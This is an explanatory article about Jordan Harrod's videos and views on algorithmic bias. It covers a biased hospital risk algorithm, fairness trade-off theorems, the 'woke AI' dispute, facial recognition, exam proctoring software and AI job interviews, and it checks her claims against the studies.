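# Jordan Harrod's videos on algorithmic bias, fairness and AI harms

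## Who Jordan Harrod is and what her videos cover

Jordan Harrod is an American medical engineering researcher who has made YouTube videos about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. She covers the AI that people encounter in daily life, often without having chosen it, and how it affects them. Much of her work touches on algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them.

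Harrod started the channel for fun under the name everydAI, having seen few people talk casually about machine learning. AI4K12's *EverydAI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI teaching material, describes it as a series of five- to ten-minute videos for viewers from middle school upwards. By August 2021, when the university profiled her in MIT News' *Jordan Harrod*, she was releasing a video a week and had 70,000 subscribers. In February 2025 she had about 85,600, so most of her audience arrived in the first three years.

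### From medical engineering to AI

Harrod came to AI through medicine. Sports injuries had left her with chronic pain, and she told MIT News that she wanted to make tools for people with health problems like her own. She earned a degree in biomedical engineering from Cornell University in 2018. Before graduating, she spent a summer at Stanford working on machine learning for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. In *Enhancing Medical Technology With Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the youth outlet YR Media, she told Mitchell (2022) about an early project to identify MRI scans that had gone wrong during acquisition. Such faults can look like tumours and lead a doctor to diagnose an illness the patient does not have.

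Harrod's doctoral program, the Harvard-MIT Program in Health Sciences and Technology, has its engineering students work with hospital inpatients for six months, as she explained in AI6P's *AISW #056*, an interview recorded on 17 March 2025. She first studied consciousness and pain with the anaesthesiologist Emery Brown and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, partly through experiments on mice. By 2025 she was studying how sleep disorders relate to Alzheimer's disease.

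She was still a PhD candidate at the time of that interview and expected to finish within the year. Boyden's laboratory says on its undated page *Jordan Harrod* that she graduated with the PhD, but does not say when. According to the laboratory, she researched the factors that lead to a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, including some that reflect the structure of the medical system. After the doctorate she ran a consulting practice, co-owned a streaming platform and made more videos about AI.

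Her medical background shows in how she frames AI. As an undergraduate, she noticed that health data was messy and inconsistent, and that researchers left much of it unused. Someone at Cornell who worked on AI ethics then introduced her to the field. She told AI6P that she entered it asking how to understand and help people, and how technology might help with that. She also links health care to the disputes over using artists' work to train AI, since both raise the question of who owns what comes from a person, whether a drawing or data from their body.

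Harrod draws on her own experience in her arguments about AI. She is a Black, queer, autistic woman with ADHD and chronic health problems, and she told AI6P that this makes her "the avatar of the person who could stand to be most harmed" by AI. But she added that she also gets a great deal out of it. She dictates tangled thoughts for twenty minutes and has a chatbot put them in order. Her doctor can talk with her instead of typing because an AI scribe writes up the consultation. With any tool, she asks how she can use it with the least harm and whether it can take over something she struggles to do.

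Harrod's experience is evidence that a person in an at-risk group can still find a particular tool useful, but we can learn little from it about how often such tools harm others in the group. She acknowledges that she is an unusual patient, because she has clinical and technical training and attends a concierge practice, where patients pay for more of the doctor's time. She said her parents might well be uncomfortable with the same scribe because they would have no way to judge whether it was safe or would represent them properly.

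### How she makes a video

Harrod described her method in *v0*, the August 2024 launch issue of her newsletter *es machina*. Every video starts with a question. Her research and writing raise more questions, so she researches and writes again. Several days of research, interviews with experts and more than 10,000 words of writing become a video of about ten minutes. As an example, she described reading case law on legal personhood until two in the morning for an answer that would almost certainly not make the final cut. A single video therefore leaves out much of what she found, and she planned to use the newsletter for that material and for ideas that never became videos.

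For a time she also analyzed the technical details of each new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She stopped in 2023. She told AI6P that she disliked the videos she was making and could no longer tell whether the opinions in them were her own, and that she more or less stopped using AI for about six months. In the newsletter, Harrod wrote that she then remembered her interest in AI had come from curiosity about why people do what they do and what that reveals about the things they make. A weekly report on model updates left little room to explore those questions.

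Harrod now uses AI in her own production, within limits. For a newsletter, she dictates notes, has Anthropic's chatbot Claude turn the transcript into a rough draft, and then writes the text from scratch with the draft open beside her. She ends with a note saying what she used. She edits video with an AI-powered program but largely avoids AI-generated images and footage. When she does use them, she looks for a company that got permission from the artists whose work it trained on and paid them.

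A good part of her work is correcting other people's accounts of research. She complained to MIT News about headlines that turn a small study in mice into a mind-reading machine. She says that about once a month she posts a demand that journalists link to the studies they write about, because important details of a study's design are often missing from the article. One of her examples is a Microsoft study of AI use and critical thinking, which she thinks measured critical thinking in an odd way. She is less strict about sources in conversation. During the AI6P interview she cited several studies from memory, without titles and sometimes unsure who wrote them, so her references need checking before anyone relies on them.

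She has also given a TEDx talk on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use and judge AI systems. Later, giving one reason she thinks it is important, she recalled research in which people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it because they took the hype at face value, while people who knew more became choosier. She was troubled by the commercial advice that came with the finding, that companies might sell more by leaving AI mysterious.

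### The harms she covers

The written record of Harrod's views consists mainly of interviews and newsletters, of which the AI6P transcript is the fullest. The podcast *Last Week in AI* also has an audio interview with her, *Jordan Harrod on being an AI researcher and educator* (29 June 2021). For most of the videos, the record has only a title or short description, which shows what she chose to discuss but not what she concluded.

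As of August 2021, her most popular video was about software that monitors online exams, and many of its viewers during the pandemic were students. By June 2022 she had also released "Can AI Recognize You From Your Walk?", "How AI Learns to Cheat" and "Edge Computing, Explained", the three titles that Mitchell singled out. Another video, about 25 minutes long, addressed the complaint that chatbots are politically correct. In March 2025 Harrod recalled its title as "Is AI too woke?"

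For another video, Harrod made a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, on a $100 budget. It imitated Tom Scott, a British YouTuber who took part in the project. In *Scientist Jordan Harrod Builds an "AI Tom Scott" Deepfake*, an article on the technology site Hackster, Scott said that putting a new face on a body double was already routine, and that this project aimed to replace him completely with "an automated digital puppet". Hackster found the result imperfect but surprisingly convincing, and credited generative adversarial networks (GANs) with everything in it, from the script to the picture. It is doubtful that GANs produced the script, since programs that write are usually language models.

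A GAN consists of two models trained against each other. Harrod explained to AI6P that one model generates an image or a sound from random noise, and the other evaluates whether it resembles the real thing. Training continues until the first model's output passes as real. She concluded from this design that programs that detect synthetic media are always catching up with programs that make it. She had heard of video makers who paid a stock library for footage shot by people, then learned from angry viewers that some of it was AI-generated.

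The low price of the Scott deepfake relates to her main worry about synthetic speech, which is how easy it is to use. She told Mitchell that it has good uses, such as dubbing a video into another language, but that anyone can find a system online and misuse it without expertise. She is at risk herself, since fake profiles and channels in her name are common and hundreds of hours of her voice and face are online for anyone to copy.

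Harrod is also concerned about the automated moderation of what people post. She publishes on Nebula as well as YouTube. Nebula is a subscription service run for video makers, and in March 2021 it had 200,000 paying members and no recommendation algorithm, according to the BBC's *Why popular YouTubers are building their own sites*. She told the BBC that some subjects would be hard to cover on YouTube. Her example was a video on how algorithms moderate hate speech, which YouTube's own algorithms might flag as hate speech. Once YouTube restricts a video, the lost views are unlikely to come back. Harrod was describing a risk rather than her own experience, but YouTube's systems had recently made this kind of mistake with another Nebula creator, Lindsay Ellis, whose video was about transphobia in popular culture.

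The need for income limits how far a creator can escape such systems. Harrod said she earned about as much from Nebula as from YouTube's advertising programme, and that brand sponsorships on YouTube paid far more than either.

Her newsletter covers a wider range of topics. One issue began with a robot that folds laundry and went on to the history of household appliances. She argues that some of these appliances made more work for housewives because expectations rose with them. In the launch issue, she shares links about companies that took YouTube transcripts to train AI and recommends Madhumita Murgia's book *Code Dependent*, about the often exploited people whose labour AI depends on.

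In 2025 Harrod made a video about AI and the environment, "Should I Feel Guilty Using AI?". She was still working on it with another YouTuber in March, and it was out by the time AI6P published the transcript of its interview with her. In the interview she complained that companies release no figures on energy and water use, so outside researchers have to guess. She also made her own comparison, saying that an average day's use of TikTok equals about a hundred ChatGPT queries. She called the numbers behind it "wonky", and they are limited by the same lack of data.

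Harrod does not discuss human extinction or the loss of control over advanced AI in the AI6P interview. The closest she comes in the newsletter's launch issue is a joke, made while recommending OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4o, that the company's alignment team, the staff who work on making AI systems behave as intended, seemed to be slowly quitting. The joke is not a statement about long-term risk either way, and her focus on present harms doesn't show whether she thinks distant ones are unlikely, overrated or someone else's subject.

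### How bias gets into a system

A machine learning system learns patterns from examples, called training data. For a system like the one in Harrod's MRI project, developers might collect thousands of scans and label each "sound" or "faulty". The program guesses the label for one scan, compares its guess with the actual label, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can sort new scans if they resemble those in the collection. This procedure doesn't check whether the examples are typical of future patients, or whether the labels are correct and measure what doctors care about.

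Unrepresentative training data can make a system biased. Suppose 90% of the patients in the training data belong to one group, and developers test the system on 1,000 patients in the same proportions. It is right about 95% of the 900 and 60% of the 100. Its overall accuracy is a respectable 91.5%, but it is wrong about 40% of the smaller group. More examples from that group would usually help. Harrod's own example is language. She told AI6P that most training data is Western and in English, and that she keeps this in mind when she reads a chatbot's output.

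Biased labels are harder to repair, because more data from the same source brings more of the same mistakes. Harrod's example was ImageNet, a large academic collection of labelled pictures. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online jobs, did some of the labelling for around five cents an image, and she said that a Black person might end up labelled as a gorilla. The best-known error of this kind came from a finished product, Google Photos, in 2015, not from an ImageNet worker. But she is right that a system that learns from insulting or careless labels will reproduce them, and a high accuracy score will only mean that it agrees with the people who did the labelling. Medical records have a less obvious version of the problem. A diagnosis of Alzheimer's enters the record only if the patient reaches a doctor who looks for it, so patients with poor access to care can appear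 healthier than they are.

Bias can also come from a poor proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters, even when every entry in the data is accurate. Harrod's example is a program that helped decide which patients should get extra care and used health care spending as a sign of how ill they were. Spending also depends on money and access to care, so a poor patient can be very sick but cost the system little, and the program will then rank that patient too low.

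## Medical algorithms, "woke AI" and the claim that every system is biased

The medical case Harrod describes most fully is the program that used spending to judge illness. She told AI6P that the program had disproportionately kept people of colour and poor people from a higher level of care, and that she remembered it from a Nature paper. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) was actually published in Science. She may have been thinking of *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), a Nature comment piece that opens with the same case.

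### Sicker patients with the same score

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to rank patients by need. The industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million people a year.

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the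 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses leaves out undiagnosed conditions, so the researchers also checked blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

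Yet the algorithm was built to predict costs, and it did that well. Among the top 5% by score, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. The problem was using cost as a measure of illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

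They drew on earlier research for two possible reasons why Black patients cost less. Harrod gives the first, poverty, which can keep even insured people from care if they lack transport or can't leave work. The second is how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor. Harrod stretches the finding a little, because the main analysis compared Black with white patients and did not test whether the algorithm disadvantaged poor patients as a group, although the same mechanism makes that likely.

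The researchers measured the gap with a simulation. They swapped a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used race and known illnesses to make the swaps, and no hospital has achieved the 46.5% figure with a working algorithm.

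A second experiment came closer to a practical fix. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Predicted quantity | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
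|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also found more of the illness but less of the spending.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

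Doctors had done much less to correct the problem. They could decide whether to enrol many of the patients, and 19.2% of those who entered the program were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%. Human review was therefore a weak safeguard against the biased ranking here, even though the reviewers had medical training and access to information from the patients' records.

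### Can developers only choose the bias?

Harrod told AI6P that no one will ever have an unbiased system: "You just get to choose what the bias is." She said she had made this point in her videos too. To fix the health care algorithm, she said, "you'd have to bias it in the other direction."

Her account of the repair is misleading. Correcting a bias doesn't have to create the opposite bias, just as subtracting two kilos from the reading of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy makes it accurate. The new version of the hospital algorithm still ignored race, and nobody added points to Black patients' scores. More Black patients qualified because the new version took better account of how ill they were. Even then, Black patients were somewhat sicker than white patients with the same score, so the remaining bias was still against Black patients.

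Adding a flat bonus to Black patients' scores would also have been a worse fix than measuring illness better. It would have raised the scores of healthy Black patients who did not need a nurse, and it would not have helped a sick white patient who had spent little because he lived far from a clinic, whereas a better measure can.

Harrod's claim that developers make choices is better supported. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of what to predict "perhaps the single most important decision" in building such an algorithm. As long as equally sick patients in the two groups have different costs, the same score cannot represent both the same cost and the same level of illness in each group. Someone has to decide which matters more, and the manufacturer, like most of the industry, chose cost.

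A mathematical argument also supports part of her claim. It came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true, because a score that is equally reliable for two groups will have different error rates for them if they reoffend at different rates. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

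Her argument needs three measures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a trait whom a system wrongly flags as having it. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the trait whom it misses. The predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have the trait. If *p* is the share of a group that has the trait, then

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

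Suppose a system has a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A has the trait, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

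The system misses the same proportion of people with the trait in each group, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But if the trait is reoffending, a member of group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The developers could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, which allows 25 false positives instead of 100. If the system still found 400 of the people with the trait, its predictive value in group A would rise to 94%, so a flag would mean something different in each group. To keep the predictive value at 80%, the system could flag only 125 people in group A, and it would find only 100 of the 500 who have the trait.

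Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three fairness conditions for scores that express a probability. The first is that scores should be accurate within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people who score 30% have the trait. The second is that people who have the trait should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it should too. A scoring method can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups, and it can come close to satisfying them only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's or a doctor's estimate.

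These results support a narrower claim than Harrod's. When a trait is more common in one group, an imperfect predictor will be unequal by at least one reasonable measure. They do not show that all systems are equally biased or that every bias is unavoidable. For example, the hospital algorithm's makers could have designed it to predict illness from the start without contradicting any theorem.

The measures also rely on the records being correct, which they may not be. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, and police arrest more people where they look harder. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2018) point out that a system can satisfy either definition of fairness in the COMPAS dispute and still preserve a bias in the outcomes it learned from.

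Which inequality to accept depends on what happens to the people a system flags. A high COMPAS score can lead to a harsher penalty, so a false positive harms the person flagged. At the hospital, a high score leads to help from a nurse, so the patients the system misses are the ones harmed. Harrod told AI6P that bias is "a statistical term, at the end of the day". Statistics can show which combinations of errors are possible, but Chouldechova is right that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

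### The dispute over "woke AI"

Harrod applied the same reasoning to politics in her video on whether AI is too woke, which she called "kind of a rant". As she summarized it for AI6P, people who complain about politically correct chatbots often misunderstand how the models work and how training data shapes them. They also overlook companies' financial and legal reasons for wanting a product that is legally safe to release. On this view, a chatbot's caution can come from a company's effort to protect itself rather than from its politics.

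The complaint was common within months of ChatGPT's release. Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, reported that the chatbot refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes, replying that it did not produce partisan content, but then wrote one praising Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Comparing matched requests is a sensible test, but one pair of answers cannot show how often the difference appears.

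The critics got a stronger example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024) described one reaction, the assumption that the whole internet has a subtler slant in the same direction. Schaake (2024), a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, called the episode a failed attempt by Google to correct for bias. She asked whether technology companies should be the ones to decide what fair representation looks like.

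Gemini fits Harrod's phrase about biasing a system in the other direction better than the hospital algorithm does. Image generators trained on pictures from the internet tend to draw doctors and executives as white men, and Google tried to counteract this. Its correction also affected requests with a historically correct answer, such as a picture of a Viking. For a picture of "a doctor", a better target is harder to define than it was for the hospital algorithm, where researchers could count illnesses. The picture might reflect the doctors of one country, or of the world, or give everyone an equal chance of appearing.

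Training data does explain some of what the critics object to. Elon Musk promoted his chatbot Grok as an alternative to ChatGPT without its politics. But according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, one of those critics, the conservative psychologist Jordan Peterson, found Grok "almost as woke" as ChatGPT and blamed the academic writing in its training data. This was his impression rather than a measurement. Still, if two companies with opposed aims end up with similar chatbots, the text that both chatbots were trained on is an obvious possible cause.

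Companies can still move a model away from its starting point. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested chatbots with two political quizzes and found that most, with the exception of Grok, had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. Quizzes are a limited test because few people ask a chatbot for its position on a list of issues, and a model that refuses may still lean one way when it summarizes the news. Brookings concluded that political bias can't be completely removed because of how developers train these models, which is close to Harrod's position.

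In a 2022 passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly predicted "endless political battles" over which biases are correct for a model. He also expected companies to make a single model display different biases in different markets.

Harrod's explanation is weakest where a company deliberately alters a model's answers without disclosing it. *How to prevent woke AI, part one*, from the newsletter Out of Control, defines "woke AI" as this kind of hidden, intentional manipulation. That definition covers both Gemini's images and the episode in which Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed a rogue employee for changing the instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. Few people would call those remarks woke in the usual sense, but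 the definition is useful because it distinguishes a slant that a model absorbed from its data from one that somebody added on purpose. A critic can accept everything Harrod says about training data and still object to deliberate manipulation.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", partly follows this distinction. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. The order has no expiry date. It does not regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

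The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the dogma it forbids. The blog A Future Worth Thinking About objects that such directives use "woke" and "ideological bias" as labels for DEI, critical race theory and transgender issues. This criticism of the wording is fair, because although a rule against hidden manipulation could apply to any ideology, a buyer who has the rule's one named example in mind will look harder for some biases than for others. Vendors who want the contract have a reason to do the same, so Harrod's point about money applies to the remedy as well as to the original complaint.

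Harrod hopes that people would support much more of the work on AI ethics if they understood what bias means and what correcting it involves. That may be true of the hospital algorithm, where the correction sent help to sicker patients. Better understanding is less likely to settle the argument over chatbots, because many of Gemini's critics knew that Google was trying to correct a bias and objected to the correction.

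### AI note-taking in clinics

Harrod believes every system is biased, but she still welcomes her doctor's AI scribe because it frees him from typing. Christopher Sharp, a physician and the chief medical information officer at Stanford, gives the same reason in Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*. When a patient told him about her sister's death, the software recorded the clinical details so he could listen.

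Her support is conditional. She praised her own doctor for telling her about the tools he uses, but told AI6P that staff often have neither the training nor the time to explain them, especially when a hospital changes products every six months. Many Black patients have reason to be wary of the medical system even before software is involved. When her 93-year-old grandfather fell and went to a veterans' hospital, her mother insisted that the family go in with him so that he would have a witness and someone to take notes.

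This gave Harrod an idea for a product, a scribe that could give patients their own notes, or the information the doctor receives, in a form they can use. US patients can already read most of their clinical notes online, but doctors write them as SOAP notes, a professional format that covers the patient's account, the examination findings, the assessment and the plan. Harrod can follow a SOAP note because of her clinical training, but she says the average person cannot.

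A case from the University of California, San Francisco, shows why a readable copy would matter. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring there, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient had clearly decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." One mistake is little evidence of how often scribes make errors, or whether they make more with some patients than with others. But the patient had been in the room when the decision was made and could have caught this error at once.

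## Facial recognition, exam proctoring and automated job interviews

When software judges people from a photograph, a webcam or a recorded answer, they may never learn how it reached its result or even that it was used. Unlike the patient in the tacrolimus case, they therefore often have no chance to catch an error. Harrod has covered several such systems, including one that identifies people by their walk, one that monitors students during exams and one that interviewed her for a job.

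### Matching a face or a walk to a name

Face detection finds a face in an image, and face recognition matches a face to a particular person. A recognition system first detects the face and adjusts the picture so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A model then turns the face into a list of numbers. The model has been trained on many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. If two lists are similar enough to pass a threshold, the system reports a match.

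A phone compares the face in front of it only with its owner's, while a police search compares one face with a whole database and so has many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search of ten million photographs for someone who isn't among them will produce about ten false matches. If the error is ten times as common for one group, the same search among ten million members of that group will produce about a hundred.

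*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study of bias in face analysis. It tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, rather than programs that detect or recognize faces. Buolamwini did the research at the MIT Media Lab, and Harrod told AI6P that she had also worked there. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded each person's skin tone, and ran the pictures through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the products. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

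| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The errors fell within about a year of the companies learning of them, so much of the gap was avoidable. This counts against taking Harrod's remark that developers can only choose their bias to mean that they can't reduce it. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon's product, which the first study had left out, and it misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women. Public criticism may have pushed the first three companies to act, but comparing so few companies can't establish that.

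The main evidence on facial recognition itself comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. In 2019 it reported on 189 of them, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many of the algorithms had false positive rates 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. False positives were also generally more common for women than for men. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have the high error rates for East Asian faces, which points to training data as a likely cause. The most accurate algorithms tended to have the smallest gaps between groups, and a few used for database searches had no gap that NIST could detect. NIST continues to test new submissions and publishes their false positive rates by sex, age and region of birth.

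A good algorithm on NIST's list doesn't help a suspect if the police use a different one or set the threshold low. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search their national database. At one lower threshold, the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people who were not in the test database.

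A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest when investigators treat it as evidence. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after facial recognition software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a watch thief. Before the arrest, a security contractor who had watched the store's video but had not witnessed the theft picked Williams out of a set of photographs. This added little to the software's match, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the image, and a person comparing the two was likely to see the same resemblance.

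In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, nearly all of Black people. Others have come to light since, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because police departments often don't disclose that they ran a search and nobody knows how many searches were successful. But in these cases officers failed to make simple checks, much as the doctors in the hospital program rarely corrected its ranking. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams addresses this by barring officers from making an arrest on a search result alone, or from going straight from a search result to a photo line-up.

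Harrod's video "Can AI Recognize You From Your Walk?" covered gait recognition, which can identify people without seeing their faces. A typical system cuts the walker's outline from each frame of a video, and a model turns the sequence of outlines into a list of numbers to compare with lists from other videos. It can work at a distance or from behind, but the outline changes with what people wear and carry. In *GaitSet* (2019), Chao and colleagues tested a system on a standard research collection of 124 walkers. It picked the right person 95.0% of the time when people walked normally, 87.2% when they carried a bag and 70.4% when they wore a coat. The task would be harder on a city street, where the system would have to tell far more people apart, including some whose walk had changed through injury or age.

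### How software flags a student

Students used Harrod's popular video on exam proctoring to understand how AI proctors detect cheating, according to MIT News' *Jordan Harrod*. Wayground's online quiz *Can AI Proctors Detect Online Exam Cheating?* accompanies a video that is very probably hers. Judging by the questions, the video covers the move from remote human proctors to automated ones, the difficulty of building an unbiased training set, reports that the software may fail to identify students of colour, and the feeling of being constantly watched.

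AI proctoring usually starts with an identity check, in which the student holds up an ID card and the software compares its photo with the face on the webcam. Many systems then ask the student to film the room. During the exam, the software restricts what the computer can do and monitors the student through the camera and microphone. *Side-Facing Cameras and Remote Proctoring Integrity* explains that the proctor may be a human, an AI or both. The study also tested a second camera placed beside the student, which some students found difficult to set up.

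The software looks for events that might accompany cheating and marks the time of each one on the recording. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, a guide to one widely used product, includes among these events a partly hidden face, a sudden noise, a single person talking, an attempt to copy text or leave the test window, and the words that wake a voice assistant. An attempt to visit a forbidden website is fairly good evidence of cheating, but a voice may belong to a student reading a difficult question aloud, and a face may be partly hidden because the student is resting her chin on her hand.

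Because most students don't cheat, even a modest false positive rate produces many false accusations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software flags half of those who cheat and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 10 cheaters and 49 honest students, so only about 17% of the flagged students will have cheated. An instructor who reviews each recording can clear many of the 49, but this takes time, and some judgments will remain uncertain.

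The proctoring vendor ProctorU announced in an article for Times Higher Education that it would stop leaving that work to instructors and have its own trained staff watch or review every session. The company wrote that AI can detect someone blowing their nose but cannot tell whether they have an allergy or have hidden chemistry notes in the tissue. This conclusion suits ProctorU's business, since it sells human proctoring, but the company was also withdrawing one of its own products and had little reason to exaggerate that product's faults.

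A controlled test at the University of Twente in the Netherlands supports its doubts. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans and colleagues gave an exam to 30 computer science students. They asked six to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly. Proctorio's software flagged none of the six, and a person who independently checked the recordings caught only one. The sample is small, so even a system that catches 39% of cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty. Computer science students may be unusually good at evading software. But the result is hard to reconcile with a system that catches most cheats. The researchers compared Proctorio to a placebo, because most of the students believed that proctoring would deter cheating.

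False flags may also affect some students more than others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined the exam recordings of 357 students in introductory courses at an American university. The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for an instructor's attention, and it flagged women with the darkest skin most often. Face detection is a likelier explanation for the gap than behaviour, because if the software loses track of a dark face in poor light, it records that the student has disappeared.

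The student researcher Akash Satheesan found evidence of that fault in 2021. He concluded that Proctorio relied on a freely available face detection program, which he tested on a large set of photographs. Vice reported that the program failed to find a face in 57% of the pictures of Black people and 40% of those of white people. The test used still photographs, not webcam recordings of exams, so these percentages don't show how often the program fails for students. The gap between the groups and the high failure rate for everyone matter more than the exact figures.

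Satheesan had to work from the outside because vendors are reluctant to give critics access to their systems. In 2020, the vendor Proctorio went as far as suing Ian Linkletter, a librarian, after he shared links on Twitter to its training videos for instructors. Linkletter gave the talk in BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025).

### Job interviews without an interviewer

In her January 2025 newsletter edition *when your interviewer is an AI bot*, Harrod described taking an AI-powered job interview as someone with ADHD and rated it "0/10, would not recommend". In the opening of the Substack edition, which appears in Reletter's directory entry *es machina*, she connected the interview to a wider complaint about AI systems with "neurotypical standards", which suit people without conditions such as autism or ADHD. She wrote that such interviews penalize stimming, the repetitive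 movements or sounds, such as rocking or tapping, that many autistic people and people with ADHD use to stay calm or focused.

Harrod was running a workshop on the subject that week. In *4 hours left*, a newsletter issue advertising the second session, she wrote that AI can be a translation tool that helps people communicate authentically or "another layer of forced masking". Masking means hiding one's autistic or ADHD traits to pass as typical. The workshop aimed partly to help people set boundaries with AI systems, especially at work. Job applicants have little power to do this, because refusing an automated interview usually means losing the chance at the job.

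The complaint has a longer history in disability research, and AI Now Institute (2019) devoted a section of its report on disability to AI's version of "normal". Whether an interview penalizes stimming depends on what the software scores. HireVue, a large provider of video interviews, used to include facial movements in its assessments but announced in January 2021 that it had stopped. Software that scores facial movements could easily mark down someone who rocks or looks away. Software that scores only a transcript cannot detect stimming, but it may still reward short, orderly answers.

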